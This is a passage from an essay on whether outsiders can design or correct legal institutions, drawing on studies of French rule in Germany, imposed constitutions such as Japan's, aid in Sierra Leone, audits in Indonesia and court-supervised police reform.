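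The crown works because everyone can see it and can see that the others see it. A foreign foundation loses this advantage if it mails its bail manual to each judge separately without telling them who else has received it. The players must also share an idea of what a crown means. Myerson notes that in a society whose leaders carry a special staff, people might name the player holding a staff and ignore the crown. Two rival signals can divide people, as they did in Rhodesia when the Privy Council and the local judges disagreed about who governed the country.

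A signal works only if it points to an equilibrium. Myerson changes the payoffs so that players get 100 dollars each time anyone writes their own name. Everyone then writes their own name, no matter how splendid the crown is. Basu's law would fail for the same reason if the officer got 2 for ignoring defection even when nobody defected, perhaps because a factory paid for a general promise to look away. Ignoring defection would always be the officer's best choice, and no announcement could make the citizens expect otherwise for long. The designer would have to change the officer's payoff, for example with a bonus for honest work, and would then depend on whoever pays the bonus.

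In *Inside or Outside the System?* (2013), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule describe an announcement that changed international law. In 1945 President Harry Truman declared that the United States would treat the continental shelf off its coast as its own. Under international law at the time, the shelf beyond a country's territorial sea belonged to nobody, and Truman had no power to legislate for other countries. But other coastal states each had something to gain by following his example, so they made similar claims instead of objecting, and the claims became law. An announcement asking them to give up part of the seabed would have been much harder to turn into law.

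### The inside/outside fallacy

Posner and Vermeule discuss Truman while attacking a common kind of legal scholarship, in which a scholar argues that all officials try to increase their power and then recommends that judges keep the president and Congress in balance. But judges are officials too, so if the scholar is right about officials, judges will follow the recommendation only when it increases their own power. Such scholars often cite James Madison, but he made no exception for a group of selfless referees when he argued in *Federalist* 51 that ambitious officials would check one another even if none of them cared about the public good.

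Posner and Vermeule describe a mistake they call the inside/outside fallacy. A scholar takes the external point of view to explain officials' behaviour as a product of self-interest, then takes the internal point of view to advise the same officials as if they wanted to do right by the system.

Economists had already found the same problem and called it the determinacy paradox. Welfare economists used to advise governments as if governments wanted only the public good. Later economists modeled politicians as self-interested. But if such a model correctly predicts what a government will do, advice cannot change it. Brendan O'Flaherty and Jagdish Bhagwati wrote that advising such a government to lower tariffs makes no more sense than "telling the dinosaurs to wear overcoats". The law professor Charles Barzun quotes this remark in *Getting Substantive* (2013), his reply to Posner and Vermeule.

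The paradox is strongest when self-interest allows only one outcome. In Basu's game it allows two, so an adviser can help people move from one to the other without asking anyone to be unselfish.

Posner and Vermeule accept four ways out of the fallacy, but think each has a drawback. One is to argue that judges are more public-spirited than politicians, perhaps because they fear for their reputations or have absorbed a norm of neutrality. A scholar who argues this must account for evidence that, when American judges disagree, the party of the president who appointed them is generally the best single predictor of their votes.

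People may also sometimes set aside their ordinary interests, for instance in a constitutional crisis, and can then reform the system as if they stood outside it. But this needs an explanation of how they do it, because if judges use lifetime tenure to pursue their political preferences, they may also pursue those preferences when they help redesign the courts.

Officials can also try to declare a decision an exception. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court said its reasoning was limited to "the present circumstances". Posner and Vermeule reply that a later judge willing to misuse the decision would be equally willing to ignore that limit, and they point out that a few appellate courts did apply the reasoning elsewhere. Barzun answers that many more might have done so if the Court had not stated the limit.

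Posner and Vermeule's preferred solution is to give officials only information that helps them get what they already want. Power-seeking judges might listen to a scholar who warned that taking sides would lose them public support. Reformers of the filibuster, which lets a minority of United States senators block a bill, could try to show that both parties would gain from passing more laws. Such advice avoids the fallacy, but it is useful only if the public interest happens to coincide with the officials' own interests and the officials haven't noticed.

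### Barzun's defence of the referee

Barzun thinks Posner and Vermeule find an inconsistency only because they ignore the differences between judges and other officials. Footballers sometimes dive, pretending that an opponent has fouled them. Someone who proposes a stiffer penalty for diving assumes that players will abuse the rules and that referees will apply them in good faith. These assumptions are consistent because referees have a different job from players. Similarly, American federal judges have secure posts and salaries, which protect them from some of the pressures on politicians.

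Posner and Vermeule anticipated this point and argued that secure judges are free to follow their own preferences. Barzun replies that this is a disputed claim about how judges behave, whereas Posner and Vermeule had promised to criticise only the logic of other people's arguments. He also accuses them of the same fallacy, since law professors have careers and reputations to look after. If self-interest explains everyone's behaviour, Posner and Vermeule have no reason to expect their colleagues to take their advice about consistency.

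Barzun is right that no rule of logic forbids trusting judges more than politicians. Mexico's Alberto Pérez Dayán behaved much as Barzun's referee would when he voted to let stand a judicial reform he disliked. But the fallacy still has a practical lesson for designers. Someone designing a penalty for diving should know who pays and chooses the referees and whether anyone reviews the match. If the home club appoints the referees, the penalty is unlikely to work, even though the proposal is coherent.

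### Decisions that a design leaves to others

Even a designer who has examined the enforcers' motives may overlook some of the decisions they will have to make. The lawyer Mitchell Reich (2016), in *Incomplete Designs*, calls a design incomplete if it depends on later decisions about how to carry it out. A rule may use a vague standard, such as "reasonable". It may cover the agency that makes a decision but not the court that reviews it. Or it may set a task that requires a lot of organising. For example, prosecutors who must hand over all important evidence favourable to the defence need training and a system for finding it.

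Reich thinks reformers often commit a version of the inside/outside fallacy. They propose a reform because an institution makes bad decisions, then rely on the same institution to decide how the reform will work. The United States Supreme Court, for instance, uses the doctrine of standing to keep judges out of disputes that do not belong in court. But judges decide who has standing, and critics say they often do so according to their view of the underlying dispute. A judge who dislikes a strong claim can then dismiss it without explaining why it is wrong, so a rule meant to restrain judges may give them more freedom.

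The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to answer requests for records within twenty working days. Many agencies almost never meet the deadline, and courts rarely order them to. Congress set the deadline but left staffing to the agencies and let judges decide how to handle delays. Agencies get little benefit from answering quickly, and judges are reluctant to rearrange an agency's priorities.

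A treaty on consular relations requires police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. American states failed to tell 51 Mexicans who were later sentenced to death. The International Court of Justice told the United States to review these cases, and President George W. Bush instructed the states to comply. Texas refused. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that Texas had the right to refuse, and the state later executed several of the men. The treaty did not specify who could force a state to obey, and the officials who had to change their procedures had little reason to care about foreigners.

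The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to limit presidents' use of emergency powers. Presidents must declare an emergency publicly and renew it every year, and Congress can end it. Reich reports that presidents renewed emergencies indefinitely and that, as far as anyone could tell, neither chamber had ever met to consider ending one. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The original act did not allow a veto, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision on another statute made that part of the act unusable, and Congress replaced it with a procedure that does. The court thus shifted power from Congress to the president without considering the act.

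Reich's view is that designers can write precise rules where they distrust the people who will apply them, and leave other matters to officials who know more than they do. A rule that bars judges from ever consulting the records of legislative debates leaves little room for abuse, but it also stops a careful judge from learning something useful from them. The right choice depends on whether the officials' motives or the designer's own ignorance poses the greater risk.

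Reich thinks that designers do not have to predict whether an institution will adopt their proposal, since a design may be worth studying even if nobody uses it. That is reasonable for a scholar, but Posner and Vermeule would want a reformer to name someone with the power and the motive to adopt the proposal. An occupying army can adopt its own proposals, but it still needs judges and police officers who will carry them out after it leaves.

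## What happened when legal institutions were imported or imposed?

French armies occupied parts of western Germany from the 1790s and began to change the law there. They ended landlords' feudal rights, abolished the guilds that had controlled who could practise a trade, and introduced a civil code that made everyone equal before the law. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, German rulers could keep these reforms or discard them.

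In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues used French rule in Germany to test whether reforms imposed from outside hold an economy back, as Hayek's distrust of designed institutions might suggest. They compared 19 territories, using the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000 as a rough measure of prosperity. The French ruled some of these territories for up to 19 years and never ruled the others.

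In Acemoglu and colleagues' main estimate, each additional year of French rule was associated with a 0.63 percentage point higher urban share of the population by 1900, or about 12 points for the Rhineland, which France ruled for 19 years. But the standard error was 0.41, so the estimate is also compatible with no effect. The results for 1850, 1875 and 1900 are jointly close to statistical significance if larger territories are given more weight, but far from it if all territories are weighted equally. Acemoglu and colleagues are confident that the reforms did no harm but are more cautious about how much they helped.

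Coal could instead explain why the towns in the formerly French areas pulled ahead, which they did only after 1850. Several German regions began to mine it shortly after 1840. Excluding the Ruhr changes the estimates little, but the Ruhr is only one of the coal regions.

### Which French reforms lasted

A designer can learn more from what happened to the reforms themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues counted how many years each of four reforms had been in place in each territory: a civil code, the abolition of serfdom, a reform of feudal landholding and the abolition of guilds. They then averaged the four numbers. By 1850 the reforms had been in place in Brunswick for 6, 26, 25 and 7 years, which gives an index of 16.

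| Territory | Years of French rule | Ruler after 1815 | Reform index in 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | 19 | Prussia | 50 |
| Westphalia | 6 | Prussia | 28 |
| Brunswick | 6 | old dynasty restored | 16 |
| Hanover | 3 | old dynasty restored | 14 |
| Baden | 0 | own dynasty throughout | 34 |
| Saxony | 0 | own dynasty throughout | 9 |

Brunswick and Westphalia each had six years of French rule, but their reforms fared very differently. The restored dynasties based their claim to power on the old order, so they brought much of it back. In the Rhineland, people who had risen under French law fought to keep it, and Prussia, which was carrying out its own reforms, let them. Baden adopted a version of the French code without being occupied, and by 1850 it had a higher reform index than any territory the French had ruled for six years or less.

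The Rhineland's courts applied the French code until a national code replaced it in 1900. The French code is a strong candidate for an institution that turned out much as outsiders specified, which counts against the claim that outside design is impossible. A defender of the self-reference thesis would ask how Rhenish judges interpreted the code, which cannot be learned from figures on town populations. Several of the reforms were also relatively easy to transfer because they abolished something, such as a guild's monopoly. Once the courts stop enforcing the monopoly, other people can set up shop without any official having to understand French ideas about trade.

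### Borrowed law in 49 countries

Most countries got their modern legal systems from other countries. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard asked whether the way a country received its law affects how well its courts and officials work today. They treated 10 of their 49 countries, including England, France and the United States, as having developed their own law. The other 39 had imported it, mostly in the nineteenth century.

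Researchers called an importing country receptive if its lawmakers had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan's lawmakers drafted codes on a French model, then turned to a German one, and left room for local custom. Australia's settlers already knew the English law they brought with them. But Colombia's lawmakers copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. One of their few changes was to drop the rule that a new corporation needed state approval. Their successors made approval compulsory at the end of the century, when most other countries had relaxed that requirement.

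Berkowitz and colleagues combined five ratings from 1980 to 1995, of matters such as corruption and the efficiency of the courts, into an index of "legality". The 28 unreceptive countries scored 0.7 of a standard deviation lower, after adjusting for the type of law they had imported and for membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The 11 receptive countries did about as well as those that had developed their own law. The estimates imply that Colombia's income per person in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if it had been a receptive country.

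They explain this "transplant effect" by arguing that people need to understand a rule before they will use it or pay for courts to enforce it. This resembles Teubner's view that a rule's meaning depends on its surroundings, but the result is more encouraging for importers of law.

The weakest part of the study is how the three researchers classified countries. They classed Hong Kong as unreceptive, although an ordinance of 1844 excluded English law wherever local circumstances made it unsuitable. They also classed Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan as unreceptive, and all three became rich. They classed Australia, Canada and New Zealand as receptive because of their settlers, who brought money, schooling and trading connections as well as law. Only 4 of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21, so the effect of receptiveness is hard to separate from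 whatever else OECD members have in common. The results held up when the researchers reclassified a few doubtful cases, such as Mexico and Spain, but they did not try this with the Asian cases.

### How long constitutions last

Constitutions are easier to compare because they have start and end dates. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2007) covers 792 of them, the earliest from 1789. It estimates that half end within 18 years and that only 19 percent last 50. Wars and coups make constitutions end sooner, but design also affects how long they last. A constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that is hard to amend. Constitutions approved by voters or an elected convention also last longer, though only in democracies. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), a later book by the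 same researchers, adds that detailed constitutions tend to last longer.

*Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, by the same three researchers, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, examines constitutions written under foreign military control. It identifies 107 occupations since 1816, of which 26 produced at least one new constitution, for a total of 42. These had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general. Occupied countries have usually just been through a war, which endangers any constitution, and this simple comparison does not adjust for that. The researchers say that fuller statistical models show much the same pattern.

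One explanation for why imposed constitutions can fail is that a constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each powerful group does better by keeping to it than by trying to overturn it. An occupier who punishes violations gives local groups less reason to negotiate an arrangement they would keep to on their own. Cuba's 1902 constitution gave the United States the right to intervene if Cuban democracy failed. Cuban factions then refused to compromise, and each tried to get the Americans to intervene on its side.

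The list of 42 is debatable. Elkins and colleagues included constitutions written up to three years after the occupiers left, to allow for lingering influence. France's 1946 constitution therefore counts as a product of German occupation, although the French wrote it after the Germans had been driven out. West Germany's 1949 Basic Law, which a German council drafted under Allied supervision, is missing. With so few cases, choices like these could easily move the average by a year or two.

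Occupiers seem to have exported less of their own law than one might expect. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 rights and found that those written under occupation were only slightly more like the occupier's, by about half a standard deviation, than two randomly chosen constitutions are like each other. Iraqis drafted their new constitution with substantial American help, yet of the 191 constitutions in force in 2005, the American one ranked 176th in similarity to it.

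In 2008 the researchers thought Iraq's prospects were dim. But Iraq's 2005 constitution has outlived most constitutions, and Iraqis were still electing parliaments under it twenty years later. Afghanistan's 2004 constitution lasted until the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving. Survival is an imperfect measure of success, however. Iraq's constitution provides for a second chamber of parliament, which the first chamber is supposed to set up by law, but two decades later the first chamber had not passed that law.

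### Japan's constitution of 1946

Japan is the best-known success. In October 1945 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the Allied occupation, told the government to reform the constitution of 1889, under which the emperor was sovereign. Ginsburg and Melton note that most of the Japanese elite were reluctant to give up that constitution. The government's drafter, the law professor Joji Matsumoto, proposed only minor changes. After the press published his draft in February 1946, causing an outcry, MacArthur gave his own staff a week to write a replacement. He was in a hurry because other Allied governments claimed a say, and some wanted to put the emperor on trial.

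MacArthur's officers handed their draft constitution to shocked Japanese ministers in English and told them to justify any changes. The ministers won several, including a parliament with two chambers instead of one and the removal of an article that made the state the ultimate owner of all land. One of the ministers, Matsumoto, also used the translation to make changes. The Americans caught some of them, but the Japanese text grants many rights to *kokumin*, or nationals, where the American draft referred to people in general. Both sides then pretended that the Japanese had written the whole constitution. Elkins and colleagues call the process collusion more than imposition.

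They also found that, of 63 constitutions in force by 1946, the one whose rights most resembled those in Japan's new constitution was Japan's own 1889 constitution. The American constitution came sixth. The comparison probably exaggerates the continuity, because the researchers counted a right as present even if it was heavily qualified. The 1889 constitution granted freedom of speech, for example, only "within the limits of law", so parliament could restrict it by passing a statute.

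Japan's emperor and both houses of parliament adopted the new constitution as an amendment to the old one. A constitution based on the emperor's sovereignty thus authorised one based on the people's sovereignty, much as in Ross's puzzle about amendment clauses. The legal scholar Toshiyoshi Miyazawa argued that a legal revolution had already happened in August 1945, when Japan accepted the Allies' terms of surrender.

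Japanese voters had little say in the new constitution at first. The Allies treated the election of April 1946 as a kind of referendum on the draft, but few candidates discussed it. The Allies later invited parliament to review the constitution after a year or two in force, and the government chose not to change it. By then both left and right had reasons to keep it. The left valued Article 9, which renounces war and says that Japan will never maintain armed forces. The right had kept the emperor on his throne, though without power. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house and a referendum, and for decades the Socialists held enough seats to block one.

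The public also defended constitutional procedure. In 1960 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi pushed a revised security treaty with the United States through parliament while the opposition was absent. Huge protests followed, and Kishi resigned, but the treaty survived.

Japanese officials used Article 9 in ways its American drafters had not planned. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States wanted Japan to rearm on a large scale. Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida cited the article as a reason to refuse. His government still created the Self-Defense Forces in 1954, interpreting the article to allow the minimum force needed for self-defense. In 2014 Shinzo Abe's cabinet reinterpreted it again to let Japan help defend an ally under attack.

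Elkins and colleagues expected Japan's constitution to be amended within a few years of 2008, because the Socialists had collapsed. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe strongly wanted an amendment, but he left office in 2020 without achieving one. The old stalemate between left and right therefore does not fully explain why the constitution remained unchanged. Officials' freedom to interpret it flexibly may matter as much, since a government that can reinterpret a clause has less need to amend it.

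Japan also had advantages that few occupied countries share. Its ministries were still running, and the occupation governed through them. It had successfully borrowed foreign law before and had a period of party government in the 1920s. It had few natural resources, while Iraq's oil gave that country's factions something to fight over. Japan's main political groups also agreed on who belonged to the nation.

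### A lottery among villages in Sierra Leone

Armies do not choose countries at random, so a country that did well after an occupation might have done well anyway. The economists Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel avoided this problem in *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), a study of a project called GoBifo ("move forward"). The project ran in rural Sierra Leone, where chiefs and older men dominated village decisions. A lottery assigned 118 villages to the project and 118 to a comparison group.

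Each project village received about $4,700, or roughly $100 per household, to spend on things like schools, latrines and small businesses. Facilitators visited over several years to help villagers set up development committees and to insist that women and young people take part. The project's backers, including the World Bank, hoped villagers would get used to making decisions together and keep doing so after the money ran out.

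The researchers tested this by giving every village new decisions to make after the project ended. They let each village choose salt or batteries as a gift, and watched who spoke and who decided. They also handed out vouchers for building materials, which a village could use only if it raised some money of its own. The project villages had better public facilities and more trade, with an average gain of about 0.3 standard deviations. On measures of how villagers made decisions and worked together, the average gain was about 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Women in project villages were no more likely to have a say in the new decisions.

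Because the researchers had more than 300 measures to choose from, they committed in advance to a plan for analysing them. They showed that, without the plan, they could have picked results to argue that GoBifo had either strengthened or weakened village institutions.

Casey, Glennerster, Miguel and Maarten Voors returned to the villages eleven years after the project began. In *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (2023), they reported that the gains in public facilities and trade had lasted and that the project had also modestly improved institutions. The earlier null result may have come partly from measuring too soon, but the institutional effects were still much smaller than the gains in facilities and trade.

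In a related study, *Skill versus Voice in Local Development*, the same four researchers held a contest in which villages submitted proposals for infrastructure grants. Years of GoBifo's facilitation had done little to improve a village's entry. The researchers encouraged some villages to delegate the proposal to residents who had scored well on a short test of management skills, and those villages' entries were better by about one standard deviation. The villages already had capable people whom the chiefs were not using. At least for a single task, outsiders achieved more by changing who did the work than by trying to change how the village made decisions.

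### Courts that look like courts

*Looking Like a State* (2013), by the development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, describes isomorphic mimicry, the copying of an institution's form without its function. They compare it to harmless snakes that predators leave alone because they have the coloured bands of a venomous coral snake. A donor can easily check whether a government has passed an anti-corruption law or opened a training centre for judges, but it is much harder to check whether judges decide cases honestly. If the next grant depends on what the donor can see, officials have good reason to produce laws and buildings, and the donor's own staff have good reason to report them as progress.

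Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews also warn against "premature load bearing", which means giving a new organisation more work than it can handle. A court with ten trained judges might cope with murder trials but collapse if a new law also sends it every land dispute in the province.

After 2001, donor countries divided the work of rebuilding the Afghan state among themselves, and Italy took the lead on justice. Italian advisers drafted an interim code of criminal procedure with little Afghan involvement, and President Hamid Karzai enacted it by decree in 2004. Many judges and prosecutors went on using the older code they had learned. The American government alone spent more than $1 billion on at least 66 programmes to develop the rule of law. In 2015 its inspector general for Afghanistan reported that the agencies involved could not fully determine what those programmes had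 achieved.

Most Afghans took their disputes outside the official courts, which were often too slow, too corrupt or too far away. The *Afghanistan Human Development Report* of 2007 estimated that councils of elders and similar bodies handled about 80 percent of disputes. The Taliban also set up their own courts, and even some people who disliked the movement used them because they were quick and cheap and their judgments were enforced. After the Taliban took power in 2021, they dismissed the republic's judges.

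Philipp Krause of the Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank, argued in 2013 that copying an institution's form can be an early stage of building one that works. Japan's history supports him. Its nineteenth-century governments adopted Western legal codes partly to persuade foreign powers to give up their special courts in Japan. Although the codes were partly for show, Japanese courts came to apply them in earnest.

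It is hard to identify mimicry before an institution has been tried. If people call a copied court "mimicry" when it fails and "adaptation" when it succeeds, the terms don't explain the outcome. A designer needs earlier signs, such as whether litigants bring cases voluntarily and whether the losing side obeys.

### Money, time, support or self-reference?

The Americans and their allies were in Afghanistan for almost twenty years, about as long as the French ruled the Rhineland, and they spent far more. Time and money were not enough. The Rhineland had an influential local group that stood to lose if the old order returned, and a new ruler willing to listen to it. In Japan, opposing parties each wanted to keep something in the constitution. Afghanistan's official courts had few defenders who could hold out once foreign troops left. Working courts or ministries also seem to help, as does giving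 local people a chance to change the plan. It is hard to say how much each contributes, because Japan had both and Colombia's copying was entirely voluntary.

Outsiders can help create local support as well as find it. French reforms helped create a group of supporters who later defended them. A designer can try to do the same by ensuring that a new institution benefits its early users, but the dynasties that returned to Brunswick and Hanover could still override such people.

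The self-reference thesis predicts that even officials with enough money, time and goodwill will turn an imported rule into something its drafters did not choose. Very little of this evidence bears on that prediction. Town populations, investors' ratings and the ages of constitutions don't show how officials interpret a rule. GoBifo's researchers did watch people make decisions, but some villages may have gone back to their old ways simply because their chiefs preferred them. The failures are weak evidence for the thesis, because lack of support would explain most of them equally well.

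Japan is more informative because its officials accepted Article 9 and were well able to carry it out, yet they gave it a meaning that the Americans who drafted it had not intended and at one point did not want. This fits the prediction. But Japan is also the success story, so reinterpretation by insiders does not by itself make an imported institution fail, and it may even have helped Article 9 last.

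A better test would compare the decisions of officials who apply the same rule and are equally willing and equally well paid, but were trained in different legal traditions. The European directive on unfair contract terms came close to this, and English and German judges still understood "good faith" differently.

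## What happened when outsiders tried to correct existing institutions?

In 2003 hundreds of villages on the Indonesian island of Java were about to turn dirt tracks into gravel roads. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived, or for work that neighbours had done for free. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) describes an experiment he ran in 608 of these villages to test whether government auditors or the villagers themselves could better prevent such theft.

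Auditors normally checked about 4 percent of the projects. Olken chose some areas by lottery, and every study village there learned before building began that auditors would definitely come and read out their findings at a public meeting. He used a separate lottery to choose villages where he would try to strengthen supervision from inside. In some of these, his team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the builders had to account for their spending. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend uninvited, so a village head can fill such a meeting with supporters. In others, the team distributed the invitations with anonymous comment forms.

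Engineers estimated the theft by digging ten small holes in each finished road, measuring the layers of sand, rock and gravel, and working out what the road had actually cost. In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected to be audited for certain. This difference of 8.5 percentage points falls just short of conventional statistical significance, and it shrinks to 4.8 points in one version of the analysis. But it is about 9 points and statistically significant in every version that also counts culverts and other small works.

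The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent but lowered missing spending by only two or three percentage points, a drop that could easily be chance. They did reduce the theft of wages. Workers who came to the meetings could demand their own pay, while nobody had much to gain personally from complaining about gravel. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, apparently because neighbourhood heads, when they distributed the forms, gave them to people who would write something nice.

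These results are evidence that outside correction can work. Missing spending fell by about 30 percent, even though the auditors had no role in the villages and, in a country where corruption was common, might have demanded a share of the money. It fell about as much where auditors came only after construction as where they also came during it, so expecting an audit seems to have been enough to reduce it.

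The people running the projects also adapted. Relatives of a project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on an audited road, and the auditors did not check who got the jobs. The auditors also could do little to punish anyone. They found fault in 90 percent of the villages, but mostly with things like missing receipts, which seldom prove a crime. Much of the threat came from the voters who would hear the findings. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken's estimates imply that an audit cut missing spending to about 6 percent.

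Outside supervision may also weaken local supervision. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed Olken's data in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and found that the invitations and comment forms did reduce missing spending in villages without a promised audit. The effect vanished in audited villages, perhaps because people left the monitoring to the auditors. If so, a village could be worse at watching its officials after the auditors stop coming.

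Olken's auditors also had an easy standard to apply, because nobody disputed what a truckload of rock was. A police officer deciding whether to use force has to interpret a rule, and an outsider cannot use a physical measurement afterwards to check how well the officer interpreted it.

### How a court can unsettle an institution

American judges have tried for decades to correct school systems, prisons and police departments that violate people's rights. Critics doubt that judges can. A judge knows little about running a prison, and has power over the parties to the case but not over the many other bodies a prison depends on. A judge can threaten the prison's director much more easily than the guard on the night shift. The legal theorist Lon Fuller compared some problems to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand moves all the others. For example, a judge who orders a prison to hire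 more doctors also affects what else the state can afford.

Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991) is the best-known argument that lawsuits rarely bring about social change. Bagenstos, in *Social Change Litigation as Just Another Political Tool*, remarks that idealistic law students now often hear this message when they start their studies. In *Democracy by Decree* (2003), Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod also challenged the legitimacy of court orders negotiated by lawyers and officials, because these orders constrain mayors whom voters elect later.

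Sabel and Simon (2004) accept part of this criticism in *Destabilization Rights*. Judges used to issue long lists of fixed rules, and often lacked the knowledge and reach to enforce them. But Sabel and Simon think courts have increasingly turned to a different method, which works roughly as follows.

1. The plaintiffs show that an institution falls below minimum standards, often ones that its own profession has published. They usually also have reason to think that ordinary politics will not fix it, for instance because few voters care about prisoners.
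2. The judge declares that things cannot go on as they are, without saying exactly what must replace them.
3. The institution, the plaintiffs and other affected groups negotiate a plan. If they fail, the judge may impose something that none of them wants, such as closing the prison.
4. The plan sets goals and ways of measuring progress, and the parties revise it as they learn.

Sabel and Simon call the right to such a remedy a destabilization right, a term they take from the philosopher Roberto Unger. The court contributes mainly by making the old arrangement untenable. People inside the institution then supply the knowledge that the judge lacks.

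Outside correction can work because an institution's members seldom all want the same thing. The head of Arkansas's prisons encouraged a lawsuit against the prisons he ran. In Texas, a lawyer for the prison system told the state's attorney general that some conditions were worse than the prisoners alleged. Managers may also welcome a court order because it brings money they could not get on their own. Sabel and Simon compare the judge to a bankruptcy court, which stops creditors from grabbing what they can and gives them time to agree on a plan. *Courts As Institutional Reformers* (2017) develops this comparison and notes that people understand and accept the judge's role better in bankruptcy.

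Sabel and Simon thus agree with much of the self-reference thesis. They don't expect a judge to determine what a prison becomes, and they treat the insiders' control over the details as a resource. But they admit that their optimism rests on "casual observation", and some of their own examples favour detailed orders. Judges used such orders to desegregate many rural school districts in the South and to end torture in prisons. The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild argued that school desegregation went better in Wilmington, Delaware, where the court imposed specific steps quickly, than in Boston, where consultation slowed the process. Sabel and Simon reply that Boston's plan covered only the city, while Wilmington's extended to the surrounding districts. Still, a judge who can describe a bad practice exactly may get better results by forbidding it than by negotiating.

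### Police departments under supervision

After Los Angeles police officers beat the motorist Rodney King in 1991, Congress passed a law that lets the Justice Department sue police departments for a pattern of unlawful conduct. Cities usually agree to a consent decree, a negotiated list of reforms that a judge makes binding. An independent monitor then reports on each department's progress.

Studies of police consent decrees have found moderately encouraging results. In 2017, Zachary Powell and two colleagues reported that the decrees were associated with a modest fall in civil rights lawsuits. In 2020, the criminologist Li Sian Goh linked court-appointed monitoring to about 29 percent fewer killings by police, but found no clear effect from federal investigations alone.

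The economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer found in the same year that crime fell slightly after most federal investigations. But in five cities where the investigation followed a notorious case of police violence, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. They thought the most likely reason was that officers there had sharply reduced their contact with civilians. Making fewer stops is one way for officers to avoid breaking rules about stops. None of these studies used a lottery like Olken's, and cities that attract a federal investigation differ from others in many ways.

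Some reforms have lasted after supervision ended. In 1997, Pittsburgh became the first city to accept a decree under the new law. A new police chief embraced the monitoring procedures, partly to distance himself from the previous leadership. In 2005, the Vera Institute of Justice, a research group, found that most of the reforms were still in place three years after the court had lifted most of the decree.

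Oakland, California, took much longer. In 2000 a rookie officer reported that a group of colleagues known as the Riders were beating people and planting evidence in a mostly Black part of the city. Associated Press' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland Police Department after 23 years* reports that the city settled a lawsuit by 119 people for $11 million in 2003 and had to carry out 51 reforms. The city did not meet all 51 at once until May 2026, and by July the department had its sixteenth chief since supervision began.

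KTVU's *Judge ends federal oversight over Oakland PD after 23 years* reports that the department then slipped, finishing 83 percent of its most serious internal investigations within six months, short of the 85 percent target. The chief said he did not want to sacrifice the quality of complex investigations to meet a deadline. Judge William Orrick ended the supervision anyway on 29 September 2026, saying that oversight should come from the people. A commission of citizen volunteers now oversees the department, though some residents say it has too little money.

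Critics can reasonably ask whether court-ordered reform works if it takes 23 years. The monitor thought that supervision and accountability had improved, and Oakland's repeated changes of chief would have made any reform difficult. But the 85 percent target illustrates a weakness in the method, because it measures how quickly the department finishes investigations, which a court can check easily, and not whether its conclusions are right.

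Private plaintiffs brought the Oakland case, so no president could withdraw it. Decrees that depend on the Justice Department are more vulnerable to a change of president. In May 2025, under President Donald Trump, the department dropped proposed decrees for Minneapolis and Louisville that judges had not yet approved. It also closed its investigations of six other police forces and retracted its findings of misconduct. A state court still enforces a similar agreement between Minneapolis and Minnesota's human rights department.

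Once a judge has signed a consent decree, the government cannot cancel it on its own. In 2017 the first Trump administration asked a judge to delay Baltimore's police consent decree, and he signed it anyway. It was still in force in April 2026, when the court ended three more sections at the joint request of the city and the Justice Department. CBS News' *Baltimore police found compliant in several more sections of federal consent decree* also reports that several hundred police disciplinary cases were still waiting for a hearing.

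But a willing judge can release a city early. Springfield, Massachusetts, agreed to a decree in 2022 and asked for it to be dismissed when the city's contract with the outside evaluators ran out in April 2026. The evaluators had reported progress but stressed that the city needed to make that progress last. According to WAMC's *Consent decree demanding extensive reforms at Springfield PD comes to an end* (2026), the city says its reforms were largely complete before federal policy changed, and the police superintendent says he has "no desire to go back".

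### Bosnia's High Representative

The Dayton peace agreement ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1995 and divided the country into two largely self-governing regions, Republika Srpska and the Federation, under a weak central government. It also created a High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the civilian side of the peace. European Western Balkans' *Who will succeed Christian Schmidt as the High Representative in BiH?* (2026) explains that the foreign governments and organisations backing the agreement greatly expanded this mandate at a meeting in Bonn in 1997. Since then, the High Representative has been able to impose laws and dismiss officials. Unlike an American judge, the High Representative can act without a lawsuit.

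Some of what the office imposed has lasted. In 1998 it introduced common number plates that no longer showed which part of the country a car came from, which let people drive across the former front lines without attracting attention. Drivers had good reason to keep the new plates, so nobody had to go on enforcing the change.

In 2000 the High Representative in Bosnia imposed a law creating a border police force, and members of parliament challenged it. The Constitutional Court reasoned that he had acted in place of the Bosnian legislature, so his law was Bosnian law and the court could review it like any other statute. The court upheld the law, but it applied its own criteria, much as the self-reference thesis predicts.

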